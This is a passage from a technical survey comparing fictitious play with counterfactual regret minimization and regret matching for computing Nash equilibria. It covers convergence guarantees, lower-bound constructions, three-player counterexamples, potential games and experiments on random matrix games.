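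Anticipatory fictitious play computes two best responses per round instead of one, so Cloud and colleagues compared the algorithms after equal numbers of best responses. On 1,000 random two-player zero-sum games with 30 actions each, ordinary fictitious play was often ahead at the start. The anticipatory version caught up after about six best responses, and after 130 it was better in almost every game.

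Optimistic fictitious play gets a similar effect without the extra computation. Each player adds up the payoffs of every action against the opponent's past play, counts the latest round twice, and chooses the action with the highest total. Predictive CFR+ uses the same trick. On rock-paper-scissors, optimistic fictitious play also plays Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors, Scissors, Rock, with only one best response per round. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved that the players' total regret stays bounded, however long they play, in two-action zero-sum games whose only equilibrium mixes both actions. Ordinary fictitious play has no such bound. The paper's experiments on games with 15 actions showed the same pattern over 10,000 rounds.

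Updating the players in turn is less reliable for fictitious play than for CFR. Schulze found that it made XFP, CFR and his own method converge much faster on his poker model. But Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in matching pennies, a two-action game, the regret of alternating fictitious play still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds for nearly all starting points. Updating in turn may well cut the error by a constant factor without changing how quickly it shrinks in the long run.

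Markakis and Santorinaios change the step size instead. Ordinary fictitious play always moves $1/(t+1)$ of the way toward the best response. Their version tries to choose the step that minimizes the two players' NashConv. From Rock against Rock, ordinary fictitious play moves halfway to Paper, after which each player could gain $\tfrac12$ by deviating. The best step is two thirds of the way, which cuts that gain to $\tfrac13$. At that point Paper and Scissors are equally good responses, and if the tie rule selects Paper again, the best step is zero and the algorithm gets stuck. They therefore impose a small minimum step. In their tests on random two-player games, their version converged faster than ordinary fictitious play.

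With two players, the best step size is easy to find because NashConv is convex and piecewise linear along the line toward the best responses. With three players, each payoff depends on the product of two opponents' changing strategies, so NashConv curves along that line and can have several local minima.

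## What can be proved about the two algorithms

In two-player zero-sum games, CFR has a much stronger convergence guarantee than fictitious play. With three or more players, CFR's convergence proof no longer works, and fictitious play sometimes cycles forever.

### CFR's guarantee for two players

The proof has two steps. The first, which Zinkevich and colleagues supplied, limits how much regret a player can build up. As Gibson states it, player $i$'s average regret after $T$ iterations satisfies

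$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the number of information sets, and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. In two-player Kuhn poker, payoffs run from $-2$ to 2 and each player has six information sets with two actions, so the bound is about $34/\sqrt{T}$. Four times as many iterations halve the bound, and it takes 11.5 million to bring it below 0.01. Real runs usually need far fewer.

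The second step turns regret into an equilibrium gap. With a single opponent, the average payoff of a fixed strategy over all the rounds equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. Player 1's average regret is therefore

$$\frac{R_1^T}{T} = \max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \bar\sigma_2^T) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(\sigma^t),$$

and player 2's has the same form. When you add the two, the payoffs the players actually received cancel, because the game is zero-sum. What remains is exactly the NashConv of the average profile. If both average regrets are below $\varepsilon$, then NashConv is below $2\varepsilon$.

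This argument covers any method that keeps regret low. Gibson extended it to two-player games that are nearly zero-sum. If the two players' payoffs always sum to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then neither player can gain more than $2(\varepsilon + \delta)$ by deviating from the average profile.

Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) note in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that $1/\sqrt{T}$ is also the best possible worst-case rate for regret matching, even with the floor at zero that CFR+ uses. CFR+ is much faster on most games, but no one has proved a better exponent for it.

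### Karlin's conjecture about fictitious play

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, her proof only shows that the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. Each player in two-player Kuhn poker has 64 pure strategies, so the bound shrinks as $t^{-1/126}$, and halving it takes about $10^{38}$ times as many rounds.

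Fictitious play looked much faster than this in practice, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that its true rate is $t^{-1/2}$, the same as CFR's. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this rate arises. The first $k$ of the ever longer runs described earlier take $t = k^2$ rounds in total. The highest total rises by 2 every three runs, so after $k$ runs it is about $\tfrac23 k$. The most a player could gain is this total divided by the number of rounds, which is about $\tfrac{2}{3k} = \tfrac{2}{3\sqrt{t}}$.

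Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved a strong form of the conjecture in 2014. In their game, each player picks one of $n$ numbers, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they match. Best responses often tie in this game, and when Daskalakis and Pan broke each tie in the way that slowed convergence most, the gap shrank only as $t^{-1/n}$. With ten numbers, halving the gap takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

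A real program wouldn't break ties like this. Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono showed in 2021 that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same games if each player keeps a fixed order of preference among tied actions. So the conjecture could still have held for every sensible tie rule.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten actions per player in which the gap to equilibrium under fictitious play shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. Ties occur only in the first round, so this rate does not depend on the tie-breaking rule. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth is a setup action that the players use once at the start. They play within one copy for a while, move to the next, and eventually return to the first. The payoffs between copies make each visit proceed as if the players had just started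 that copy.

The slower rate comes from adding up the rounds and the increases in the highest total over all visits. The $k$-th visit lasts roughly $k^2$ rounds. Rock-paper-scissors raises the highest total by about the square root of the number of rounds, so this visit raises it by roughly $k$. After $k$ visits, the players have played about $t = k^3$ rounds and the highest total is about $k^2$. The gap is the highest total divided by the number of rounds, which is about $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

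For each whole number $k \ge 2$, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then constructed a game where fictitious play converges at rate $t^{-1/k}$ (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026). They start from rock-paper-scissors and enlarge the game step by step. Each step keeps the previous game intact and adds $2k+3$ actions. One of these ends a long stretch of play in the old game, and the rest restore the relative totals so that another stretch can begin. After the first round, each player has a single best response, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter. The researchers developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof by computer in Lean.

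| Rate of the gap | Actions per player | Extra rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 | 4 times as many |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 11 | 8 times as many |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 20 | 16 times as many |
| $t^{-1/8}$ | 76 | 256 times as many |

Therefore, no convergence rate with a fixed exponent holds for fictitious play in all two-player zero-sum games. CFR has such a rate, so its theoretical guarantee for two players is clearly better. However, the games used to prove this about fictitious play are elaborate constructions, and they don't show that it is this slow on ordinary games or on poker. Abernethy and his co-authors leave open which kinds of games fictitious play solves at Karlin's rate.

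Some of the slowness comes from moving in discrete steps. In continuous fictitious play, an idealised version in which the averages move smoothly toward the current best responses, the gap shrinks as $1/t$. Markakis and Santorinaios proved the same rate for their own version, which optimises the step size, but the constant in their bound depends on the game and can make the bound weak.

### What low regret guarantees with three players

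The two-player proof relied on payoffs summing to zero and on each player having a single opponent. Three-player poker is still zero-sum, but each player now has two opponents. Their strategies can be correlated over time, and averaging each one separately loses that correlation.

In a small three-player game, players 2 and 3 each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Player 1 chooses Safe, which always pays 0.25, or Bet, which pays 1 if the other two mismatch and 0 if they match. Suppose players 2 and 3 alternate between (A, A) and (B, B), while player 1 always plays Safe.

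No player has any regret. Players 2 and 3 earn 1 in every round, the most they can. Player 1 earns 0.25 and would have earned 0 by always betting, because the others never mismatched. But the average strategies of players 2 and 3 are each half A and half B. If they play these averages independently, they mismatch half the time, so Bet earns 0.5. Player 1 can then gain 0.25 by switching to Bet, so the equilibrium gap of the average profile is 0.25.

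Low regret guarantees an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which all players use their strategies from the same round, picked at random from the $T$ rounds. This requires the players to coordinate on a round, and poker players have no way to do so. Gibson remarks that it is unclear how a practitioner should use such an equilibrium, or why CFR's average strategy should work well in these games, although that strategy has done well in competitions.

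A coarse correlated equilibrium can even include actions that are plainly bad. Gibson gives a two-player game in which the column player always gets 0 and the row player's payoffs are:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | $-1$ | 1 |

Row C is worse than row B whatever the column player does. Yet playing (A, a) half the time, (B, b) a quarter of the time and (C, b) a quarter of the time is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The row player earns 1.25 on average, compared with 1 from always playing B and 0.5 from always playing A.

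The three-player example shows only that a proof based on regret alone cannot rule out a large equilibrium gap. It doesn't show that CFR would alternate in this way, and regret matching would not do so in such a simple game. If players 2 and 3 both lean toward A in the first round, for instance, they both play A in every later round.

### Where fictitious play ends up

In the same situation, fictitious play would have player 1 choose Bet, because it responds to the separate averages. Each player acts as if every opponent used a fixed strategy, independent of the others, an assumption that *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games* (2015) describes as naive. This is a poor model of opponents whose actions are correlated, but it is the right model for finding a Nash equilibrium, which also consists of fixed, independent strategies.

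This leads to the main guarantee for fictitious play with any number of players: if its average strategies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Any action with positive weight in the limit must have been a best response infinitely often, to averages ever closer to the limit. Payoffs change continuously with the strategies, so the action is also a best response to the limit itself, and every player therefore uses only best responses there. Low regret doesn't guarantee this. In the alternating example, the averages also converge, but player 1 can gain by deviating from the limit.

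Fictitious play can have high regret even when it finds an equilibrium. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example in which two players each choose L or R and earn something only if they match. Matching on L gives them 1 and $\sqrt2$ respectively, and matching on R gives them $\sqrt2$ and 1. If they start on different sides, they always switch in the same round and so never match. Each earns 0 forever, although one fixed choice would have earned at least 0.59 per round. Their average strategies still converge to the game's mixed equilibrium, so the mismatches do no harm if a program outputs only the averages.

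However, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the averages need not converge, using a game in which two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if they choose the same number. Player 2 earns 1 by choosing the next number after player 1's, where 1 follows 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses every number a third of the time.

If both players start with 1 and break ties in favour of the lowest number, they play (1, 1) for one round, (1, 2) for two, (2, 2) for four and (2, 3) for seven. The next runs last 11, 17, 26 and 39 rounds, as player 2 repeatedly moves to the next number and player 1 follows. In rock-paper-scissors, each run is two rounds longer than the last, so each run makes up a smaller share of the history. Here, the runs grow by a factor that approaches 1.47, so each later run makes up about a third of all rounds played by the time it ends.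 The averages therefore keep swinging around the equilibrium, and NashConv stays near 0.28.

Wu, Mu and Yang (2024) report in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games* that other games with three actions per player produce much more complicated paths than this cycle. They also list classes of games where fictitious play converges, including two-player games where one player has only two actions.

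Shapley's game has two players, but their payoffs do not sum to zero. Adding a dummy player, as in the opera and football example, makes it a three-player zero-sum game, and fictitious play cycles in the same way. Fictitious play is therefore not guaranteed to converge in zero-sum games with three players.

Regret matching does no better than fictitious play in Shapley's game. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that regret matching, and a broad class of similar rules, end up either at the game's equilibrium or on the same cycle as fictitious play. On the cycle, the players never choose the three combinations of actions that give both of them 0, so their payoffs sum to 1 per round, compared with $\tfrac23$ at equilibrium. They have no regret on the cycle, so these rules give them no reason to leave it.

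### Does averaging explain fictitious play's results?

Ganzfried found that fictitious play usually got closer to equilibrium than CFR in games with three or more players. Fictitious play's separate averages could explain this. That explanation is an unproved inference, but Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved part of what it depends on.

Once a player's largest regret is below $\varepsilon$, any action with positive regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the history of play. This is because such an action would have earned more than the player actually did, and the best action would have earned at most $\varepsilon$ more than the player did. Regret matching plays only actions with positive regret, as long as there are any, so it becomes fictitious play with small errors as regret falls.

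With two players, the history of play is just the opponent's average strategy, so the two algorithms should end up behaving alike. With more players, it is the joint history of the opponents' actions, and the algorithms can behave differently. The exception is polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games against each opponent. Each of those payoffs depends on only one opponent, so correlation between the opponents' actions does not affect the player's expected payoff.

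If this explanation is right, fictitious play should have little advantage in two-player games, even when they are not zero-sum, or in polymatrix games with any number of players. In other games, its advantage should grow with the number of players. Ganzfried's results mostly fit these predictions. In random games with ten actions per player, fictitious play's average gap was smaller than CFR's by 0.4% in two-player games that were not zero-sum (a statistical tie), 7% with three players, 20% with four and 32% with five, although the five-player runs had only a tenth as many iterations. The two methods also tied in five-player polymatrix games.

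The evidence for this explanation is limited. The methods tied in some games where it predicts a difference, such as random games with four players and three actions. In the polymatrix games, both gaps were only around 0.0006, so neither method could beat the other by much. Correlation also matters only while CFR's strategies keep changing together. If they converge, the joint history becomes more like independent play and the problem disappears.

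One could test this explanation directly by comparing two payoffs for each action: its average payoff against CFR's joint history of play, and its payoff against the players' separate average strategies. If the explanation holds, the two should differ most in the games where CFR does worst.

### Dominated actions

Gibson proved a different kind of guarantee for CFR, which holds with any number of players. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more whatever the opponents do, as with calling a bet with the lowest card in Kuhn poker. Removing such actions can make others dominated. In two-player Kuhn poker, once player 2 never calls with the jack or folds the king, player 1 should never bet with the queen, because player 2 will call only with the king. Game theorists call actions removed this way iteratively strictly dominated.

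In a matrix game, suppose a dominated action earns at least $\varepsilon$ less than its alternative in every round. After $T$ rounds, its regret is at least $\varepsilon T$ below the alternative's. The alternative's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the dominated action's regret eventually becomes negative, and regret matching then stops playing it. The same reasoning then applies to any action that was good only against the removed one.

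In a game where payoffs span a range of 1, each player may have two actions, one of which yields 0.01 less than the other in every round. The regret bound then allows regret matching to take up to 20,000 rounds to permanently stop playing the worse action.

For game trees, Gibson proves that CFR's average strategy plays every iteratively strictly dominated action with probability approaching zero if two conditions hold. First, the opponents must keep reaching the action's information set often enough, because CFR weights regrets by the probability that they lead there. Second, there must be few iterations in which some information set has no positive regret, since CFR then picks an arbitrary strategy there. Gibson could not prove that the second condition always holds, but found in experiments that such iterations become rarer over time.

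The theorem gives stronger guarantees for the strategies that CFR plays from round to round than for their average. The average of a no-regret sequence can be strictly dominated. Suppose the row player's action A earns 3 against a and 0 against b, B earns 0 against a and 3 against b, and C always earns 2. If the players alternate between (A, a) and (B, b), the row player earns 3 per round and has no regret. The average, half A and half B, earns only 1.5 against anything, so C strictly dominates it. Regret matching would not produce this result in a two-player game, because it plays only near-best responses to the opponent's average. Still, Gibson concluded that with three or more players there is no clear theoretical reason to prefer the average to the latest strategy. He suggested using the latest one, which halves the memory CFR needs.

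The guarantee is most useful in games where dominance settles many decisions, such as Kuhn poker. Ganzfried objects that only a very small fraction of actions in Texas hold'em are iteratively dominated. Gibson concedes that only obvious errors, such as folding the best possible hand, can be identified in three-player hold'em, and he leaves open how much the theorem explains CFR's success there. Two strategies that avoid every dominated action can still differ greatly in how often they bluff.

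The theorem also gives CFR no advantage over fictitious play. A strictly dominated action is never a best response, so fictitious play never chooses one after the first round. The action's weight in the average then shrinks toward zero, and actions that were good only against it eventually stop being best responses too. Wu and colleagues therefore count games that iterated dominance solves completely among those where fictitious play converges.

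### Potential games

Both algorithms have further guarantees in potential games, where a single function changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The simplest case is a game where everyone receives the same payoff. Poker is not a potential game, because every potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and even two-player Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium.

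Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in potential games with any number of players. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that in games close to potential games, the players' average strategies end up in a small region around the equilibria. The size of that region depends on how far the game is from a potential game.

However, fictitious play can converge extremely slowly. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) gives two-player games with identical payoffs where the time to reach equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, however ties are broken. In the six-action version below, both players get the amount in the chosen cell, or 0 if it is empty.

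| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | | | | | 3 |
| B | | 6 | | | 7 | |
| C | | | 10 | 11 | | |
| D | | | 9 | | 8 | |
| E | | 5 | | | | 4 |
| F | 1 | | | | | |

One player picks the row and the other the column. The only equilibrium is the cell worth 11. If the players start at the cell worth 1, they have to visit 2, 3, 4 and so on in order, spiralling inward. At each cell, one player could earn one more by switching. But when the players arrive there, the better action has a total of zero while the current one already has a large total, and fictitious play switches only when the totals cross. The run at the cell worth $v$ lasts about $v-1$ times as many rounds as the previous two runs combined. If ties delay the switch, the first six runs last 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds, and the players first reach the cell worth 11 after about 4.7 million rounds. Even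 if every tie favours switching, they need 2.5 million.

Anagnostides and colleagues adapted this construction to regret matching, which also needs exponentially many rounds, even if the players start by choosing uniformly at random. The reason is different, because here the one good action has a very negative regret from earlier rounds, and regret matching does not play it until its regret becomes positive again. This wait gets longer at every stage.

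Flooring regrets at zero, as CFR+ does, removes these waits. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in any potential game, if the players update in turn, regret matching with the floor reaches a profile with equilibrium gap at most $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. This was the first proof that the floor improves worst-case convergence, and here the improvement is exponential.

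The same games show that strategies with low regret can still be far from a Nash equilibrium. Plain regret matching gets within $\varepsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, because its regret always falls at the usual rate. But in these games, its strategies take a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium.

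## Experiments on randomly generated matrix games

Neither CFR nor fictitious play has been proven to get closer to equilibrium in games with three or more players, so researchers have compared them on thousands of random matrix games. A program can generate these games quickly and compute the equilibrium gap exactly from the payoff table. The players have no private information and make one decision each, so CFR reduces to regret matching.

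### Ganzfried's comparison

Ganzfried posted the main comparison in 2020 and published it in 2025 as *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games*. He generated games with two to five players and three, five or ten actions per player, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. For two players he also generated zero-sum games, where player 2 gets 1 minus player 1's payoff.

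Both algorithms started from uniform strategies, in which each player chooses every action with equal probability. They ran for 10,000 iterations, or 1,000 in the largest games. Ganzfried measured the equilibrium gap of each algorithm's average strategies. He used 10,000 games per setting and raised this to 100,000 when the first batch showed no statistically significant difference. If there was still no significant difference, he called the result a tie.

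Each cell below gives CFR's average gap, then fictitious play's.

| Players | 3 actions | 5 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (zero-sum) | 0.0014 / 0.0013 | 0.0024 / 0.0026 | 0.0028 / 0.0046 |
| 2 | 0.0009 / 0.0008 | 0.0038 / 0.0038 | 0.0125 / 0.0124 (tie) |
| 3 | 0.0077 / 0.0075 | 0.0231 / 0.0224 | 0.0596 / 0.0557 |
| 4 | 0.0195 / 0.0195 (tie) | 0.0512 / 0.0464 | 0.0832 / 0.0666 |
| 5 | 0.0351 / 0.0330 | 0.0663 / 0.0545 | 0.0635 / 0.0434 (1,000 iterations) |

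Fictitious play won 11 of the 15 settings, CFR won two, and two were ties. Both of CFR's wins came in two-player zero-sum games, where its gap was 8% smaller with five actions and 39% smaller with ten.

Many of fictitious play's wins are very small. In two-player games with five actions, it led by 0.00006, with a margin of error of 0.000059. Ganzfried ran the larger batch only after the first had shown no clear winner, which makes a chance difference more likely to pass the test, so this result is better treated as a tie. Fictitious play led by more than 7% only in games with four or five players and at least five actions.

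Both algorithms also left large errors in the bigger games. A gap of 0.06 means some player could gain 6% of the payoff range by switching strategy. Ganzfried warned in *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) that both can leave an extremely high gap even in very small games, and wrote in 2026 that both perform poorly on multiplayer matrix games.

### Uniform play as a baseline

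These gaps can also be judged against the gap of the uniform strategies that both algorithms started from. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* that uniform play comes close to equilibrium in large random two-player games. It comes even closer with more players.

An action's expected payoff against opponents who play uniformly is an average over every combination of their actions. With five players and ten actions each, that is an average of 10,000 independent payoffs. A single payoff has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.0029. The best of a player's ten averages is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so a typical player could gain about 0.0044 by switching from uniform play to that action. The largest gain among the five players is about 0.006.

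After 1,000 iterations, fictitious play's gap in those games was 0.0434 and CFR's was 0.0635, so both algorithms were seven to ten times as far from equilibrium as when they started. The same calculation gives uniform play a gap of about 0.019 with four players and ten actions, 0.020 with five players and five actions, and 0.043 with four players and five actions, all lower than either algorithm's gap in the same games.

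Fictitious play led CFR by more than 7% in exactly these four settings, so its largest leads show that it drifts less than CFR when both fail. With three players and ten actions, both did about as well as uniform play. In the other settings, both beat uniform play, and fictitious play never led by more than 6%.

Part of the problem is that Ganzfried reported the average strategies after the last iteration, whatever their quality. Measuring the gap during the run and keeping the best profile would never give a result worse than the starting point. It could also change the ranking, because one algorithm may get closer to equilibrium before drifting away.

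Uniform play is a strong baseline only because the payoffs are independent random numbers. In poker, a player who bets and folds at random loses heavily, so an algorithm can improve on uniform play by much more.

### Games with more structure

Ganzfried also used GAMUT, a program that generates types of games that economists and computer scientists have studied. He generated about 1,000 games of each of nine types, with five players and usually three actions per player, and rescaled the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. Fictitious play did better on six types and tied on three.

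In seven of the nine types, however, both algorithms had average gaps below 0.001. For example, in congestion games, where players share facilities such as roads, the gaps were 0.000024 for fictitious play and 0.000031 for CFR, both small enough for most purposes.

The errors were larger in two types of game. In random graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on certain neighbours, they were 0.0158 for fictitious play and 0.0179 for CFR. In covariant games, they were 0.0233 and 0.0245. In both types, the difference between the two algorithms barely exceeded the margin of error.

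The covariant games are the closest of the nine types to poker. Their payoffs follow a normal distribution, with a chosen correlation between the players' payoffs in each cell. Ganzfried set it to $-0.25$, the lowest value possible with five players. If each payoff has variance 1, the variance of the five payoffs' sum is $5 + 20 \times (-0.25) = 0$. The payoffs in every cell therefore have the same sum, as in poker, but the players have no private information. Fictitious play led by about 5% here, compared with 32% in the largest random games.

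Competitive games are also harder for learning rules in general. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, ran six rules, including fictitious play, on 1,000 random two-player games with 20 actions per player. The rules failed to converge more often in games with best-reply cycles, which are loops that arise when players keep choosing the best response to each other's last move. Such cycles become more common as players have more actions and more opposed interests. With ten actions and a correlation of $-0.7$ between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycle. Ganzfried's uniform random games have no correlation between players' payoffs, so they probably understate how often cycles arise in competitive games.

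Ganzfried tested only vanilla CFR, and faster versions such as CFR+ could rank differently against fictitious play.

### Restarting fictitious play

The result of fictitious play can depend heavily on where it starts, so Ganzfried ran it from many random starting profiles and kept the result with the smallest gap.

He first tried this on a version of Shapley's game, which is known for making fictitious play cycle. It resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 if they choose the same action. The only equilibrium is again to choose every action a third of the time. From a standard start, player 1's average strategy was $(0.31, 0.60, 0.09)$ after 100,000 rounds and $(0.39, 0.06, 0.55)$ after a million. Starting both players at the equilibrium did not help, because fictitious play counts the starting strategy as only one round of history and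 then plays a single action each round.

Ganzfried then tried 100,000 random starts. In 33,403 of them, the gap after 100,000 rounds was below 0.0001.

The proportion is almost exactly a third. Each player's first best response is equally likely to be any of the three actions, so the players choose the same one a third of the time. If both choose Rock, both then respond with Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again. After three rounds, the total payoff for every action has grown by 3, so the sequence repeats forever and the averages approach the equilibrium.

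As in Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's matching game, the players earn nothing in any round while their average strategies converge. Regret matching would not keep playing this way. Fictitious play succeeds here only because the program updates both players at once and reports just their average strategies. Ganzfried suspects that restarts would also solve the other games in Shapley's family, but he tested only this one.

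Ganzfried also tested the Doctrines Game, an eight-action coordination game that Dean Foster and Peyton Young designed to defeat fictitious play. Only 182 of 100,000 starts reached a gap below 0.0001, so a program would need about 550 starts on average. He leaves open whether some game exists that fictitious play fails to solve from every start. Even if no such game exists, this would not contradict the hardness results for equilibrium computation, since some games might need exponentially many starts.

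### Choosing better starting points

Random starting profiles can land close together, which wastes some of them. Ganzfried (2022), in *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization*, spreads them out. He chooses the first at random, then finds each later one by solving an optimisation problem that maximises its distance from the nearest earlier profile.

The table below gives fictitious play's average gap on random games with payoffs between 0 and 1. When the program uses five starts, it keeps the best result.

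| Players | Actions | One uniform start | Five random starts | Five maximin starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.0223 | 0.0069 | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0558 | 0.0152 | 0.0146 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0199 | 0.0072 | 0.0065 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0478 | 0.0151 | 0.0142 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using several starting points. Five random starts cut the gap by roughly two thirds to three quarters, and spreading them out adds only a little. With three players and five actions, two maximin starts cut the gap by 45% and 20 starts cut it by 90%. These gains are much larger than any difference between fictitious play and CFR in the original comparison.

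In the three-player games with five actions, Ganzfried also tried starting points spread evenly through the space of strategies. These starts gave a gap of 0.0082, which was worse than the gap from five random starts. He concluded that it helps to include starts near the edge of the space, where players nearly always choose a single action.

Pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, probably explain this. Once fictitious play reaches a strict pure equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching, it stays there. A random game with $n$ players and $m$ actions has $m^n$ cells, and each is an equilibrium with probability $1/m^n$, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. About 63% of large random games have at least one, and fictitious play that starts near the edge of the strategy space has a good chance of reaching it.

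A program can find these pure equilibria without fictitious play by checking every cell, since a three-player game with ten actions per player has only 1,000 cells. Even two-player Kuhn poker has no pure equilibrium, so restarts may help less in poker than these figures suggest.

Restarts also require measuring the gap after every run to choose which result to keep. This is easy for a small matrix game but infeasible for full-size Texas hold 'em. Ganzfried used restarts only for fictitious play, so his results do not show whether CFR would benefit as much from them.

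### Gradient descent on NashConv

In fictitious play and regret matching, each player improves separately. Another approach is to adjust all the strategies together to reduce NashConv. Wang, Yan and colleagues did this in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, which they presented in 2020 and posted online in 2025.

They first add a dummy player whose payoff makes every cell sum to zero. The players' actual payoffs then cancel when NashConv adds up the gains, which leaves

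$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \max_{a} u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}).$$

The program finds each player's best action, treats those actions as fixed, and calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the total. It then takes a step in the direction that reduces the total fastest, and repeats. To keep the probabilities valid, it stores an unrestricted number for each action and converts the numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its number.

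Wang and colleagues proved that the method converges if the players' expected payoffs are convex functions of the strategies. With three or more players, the payoffs usually aren't convex, and the method can then stop at a local minimum of NashConv that is not an equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on random games with two to six players and ten actions each, using 100 games per size and 1,000 iterations per method. Gradient descent had the smallest gap at every size, and did worse than another method only in an extra test on two-player games with three actions. Fictitious play did fairly well, while regret matching failed in most cases. On the GAMUT games with three to five players, gradient descent did best on nine types, but no method did best on all of them. They concluded that regret matching is not a proper method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

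Ganzfried's results support a much milder verdict on regret matching, since his two algorithms were usually within 10% of each other. Wang and colleagues ran a tenth as many iterations as Ganzfried in most settings, which may account for part of the difference. They also cite Hart and Mas-Colell's original paper for regret matching without saying which of its rules they used. That paper's main rule compares each action with the player's previous one, whereas CFR uses the simpler rule that compares each action with the player's overall payoff.

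Wang and colleagues were surprised that their method's error sometimes fell as the games grew. The likely reason is that even uniform play has a small gap in large random games, about 0.002 with six players and ten actions in the baseline calculation. Any method that stays close to uniform play will therefore do well on them. The GAMUT results are better evidence for gradient descent.

*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) provides independent support for the approach. Its program also reduces the players' total gain from deviating, but it first gives every player a bonus for randomising that is large enough to make uniform play the only equilibrium. The program then shrinks the bonus in stages and finds the new equilibrium at each stage. In almost all games this path leads to a single equilibrium, so players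 who run the program separately should reach the same one and avoid choosing incompatible equilibria.

Gemp and colleagues estimated payoffs from samples, which let them handle a game with about 1.8 billion cells (seven players with 21 actions each). They also tested the no-regret learning that earlier researchers had used for parts of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and described it as brittle. Ganzfried has since adapted gradient descent on NashConv to game trees in an algorithm called projected exploitability descent.

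### Two-player games where regret matching does better

The survey by Li, Huang and colleagues includes its own experiments on two-player games, some far larger than Ganzfried's. They ran each algorithm for 100,000 iterations on 40 games with ten actions per player, 20 games with 100 actions and 10 games with 1,000. The table gives the average gaps.

| Actions per player | Fictitious play, zero-sum | Regret matching, zero-sum | Fictitious play, other games | Regret matching, other games |
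|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0019 | 0.0129 | 0.0118 |
| 100 | 0.0047 | 0.0033 | 0.0955 | 0.0819 |
| 1,000 | 0.0094 | 0.0042 | 0.1366 | 0.1115 |

Regret matching did better in five of the six settings, even though the version in these experiments drew a single action from its mixed strategy in each round, which adds noise. Ganzfried's version used the full probabilities.

In the ten-action games that were not zero-sum, the difference is probably chance, since Ganzfried found a tie over 100,000 games of the same kind, with similar averages. The zero-sum results for larger games agree with his finding that CFR's lead grows with the number of actions. In the largest games that were not zero-sum, regret matching's gap was 18% smaller, but both algorithms again did worse than choosing at random. Their gaps were roughly four times that of uniform play, which is about 0.03.

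Li, Huang and colleagues also measured the gap for the last strategies each algorithm played. For both algorithms and at every size, the average strategies had a smaller gap than the last ones. Gibson had suggested using CFR's latest strategies with three or more players, but these experiments don't test that case.

On two-player GAMUT games, both algorithms got within 0.0002 of equilibrium in eight of the nine types. The exception was covariant games, this time with correlations from $-1$ to 1. In these games, fictitious play had the smaller gap with ten actions (0.0006 against 0.0012) and with 100 (0.0093 against 0.0125), and the two were almost equal with 1,000.

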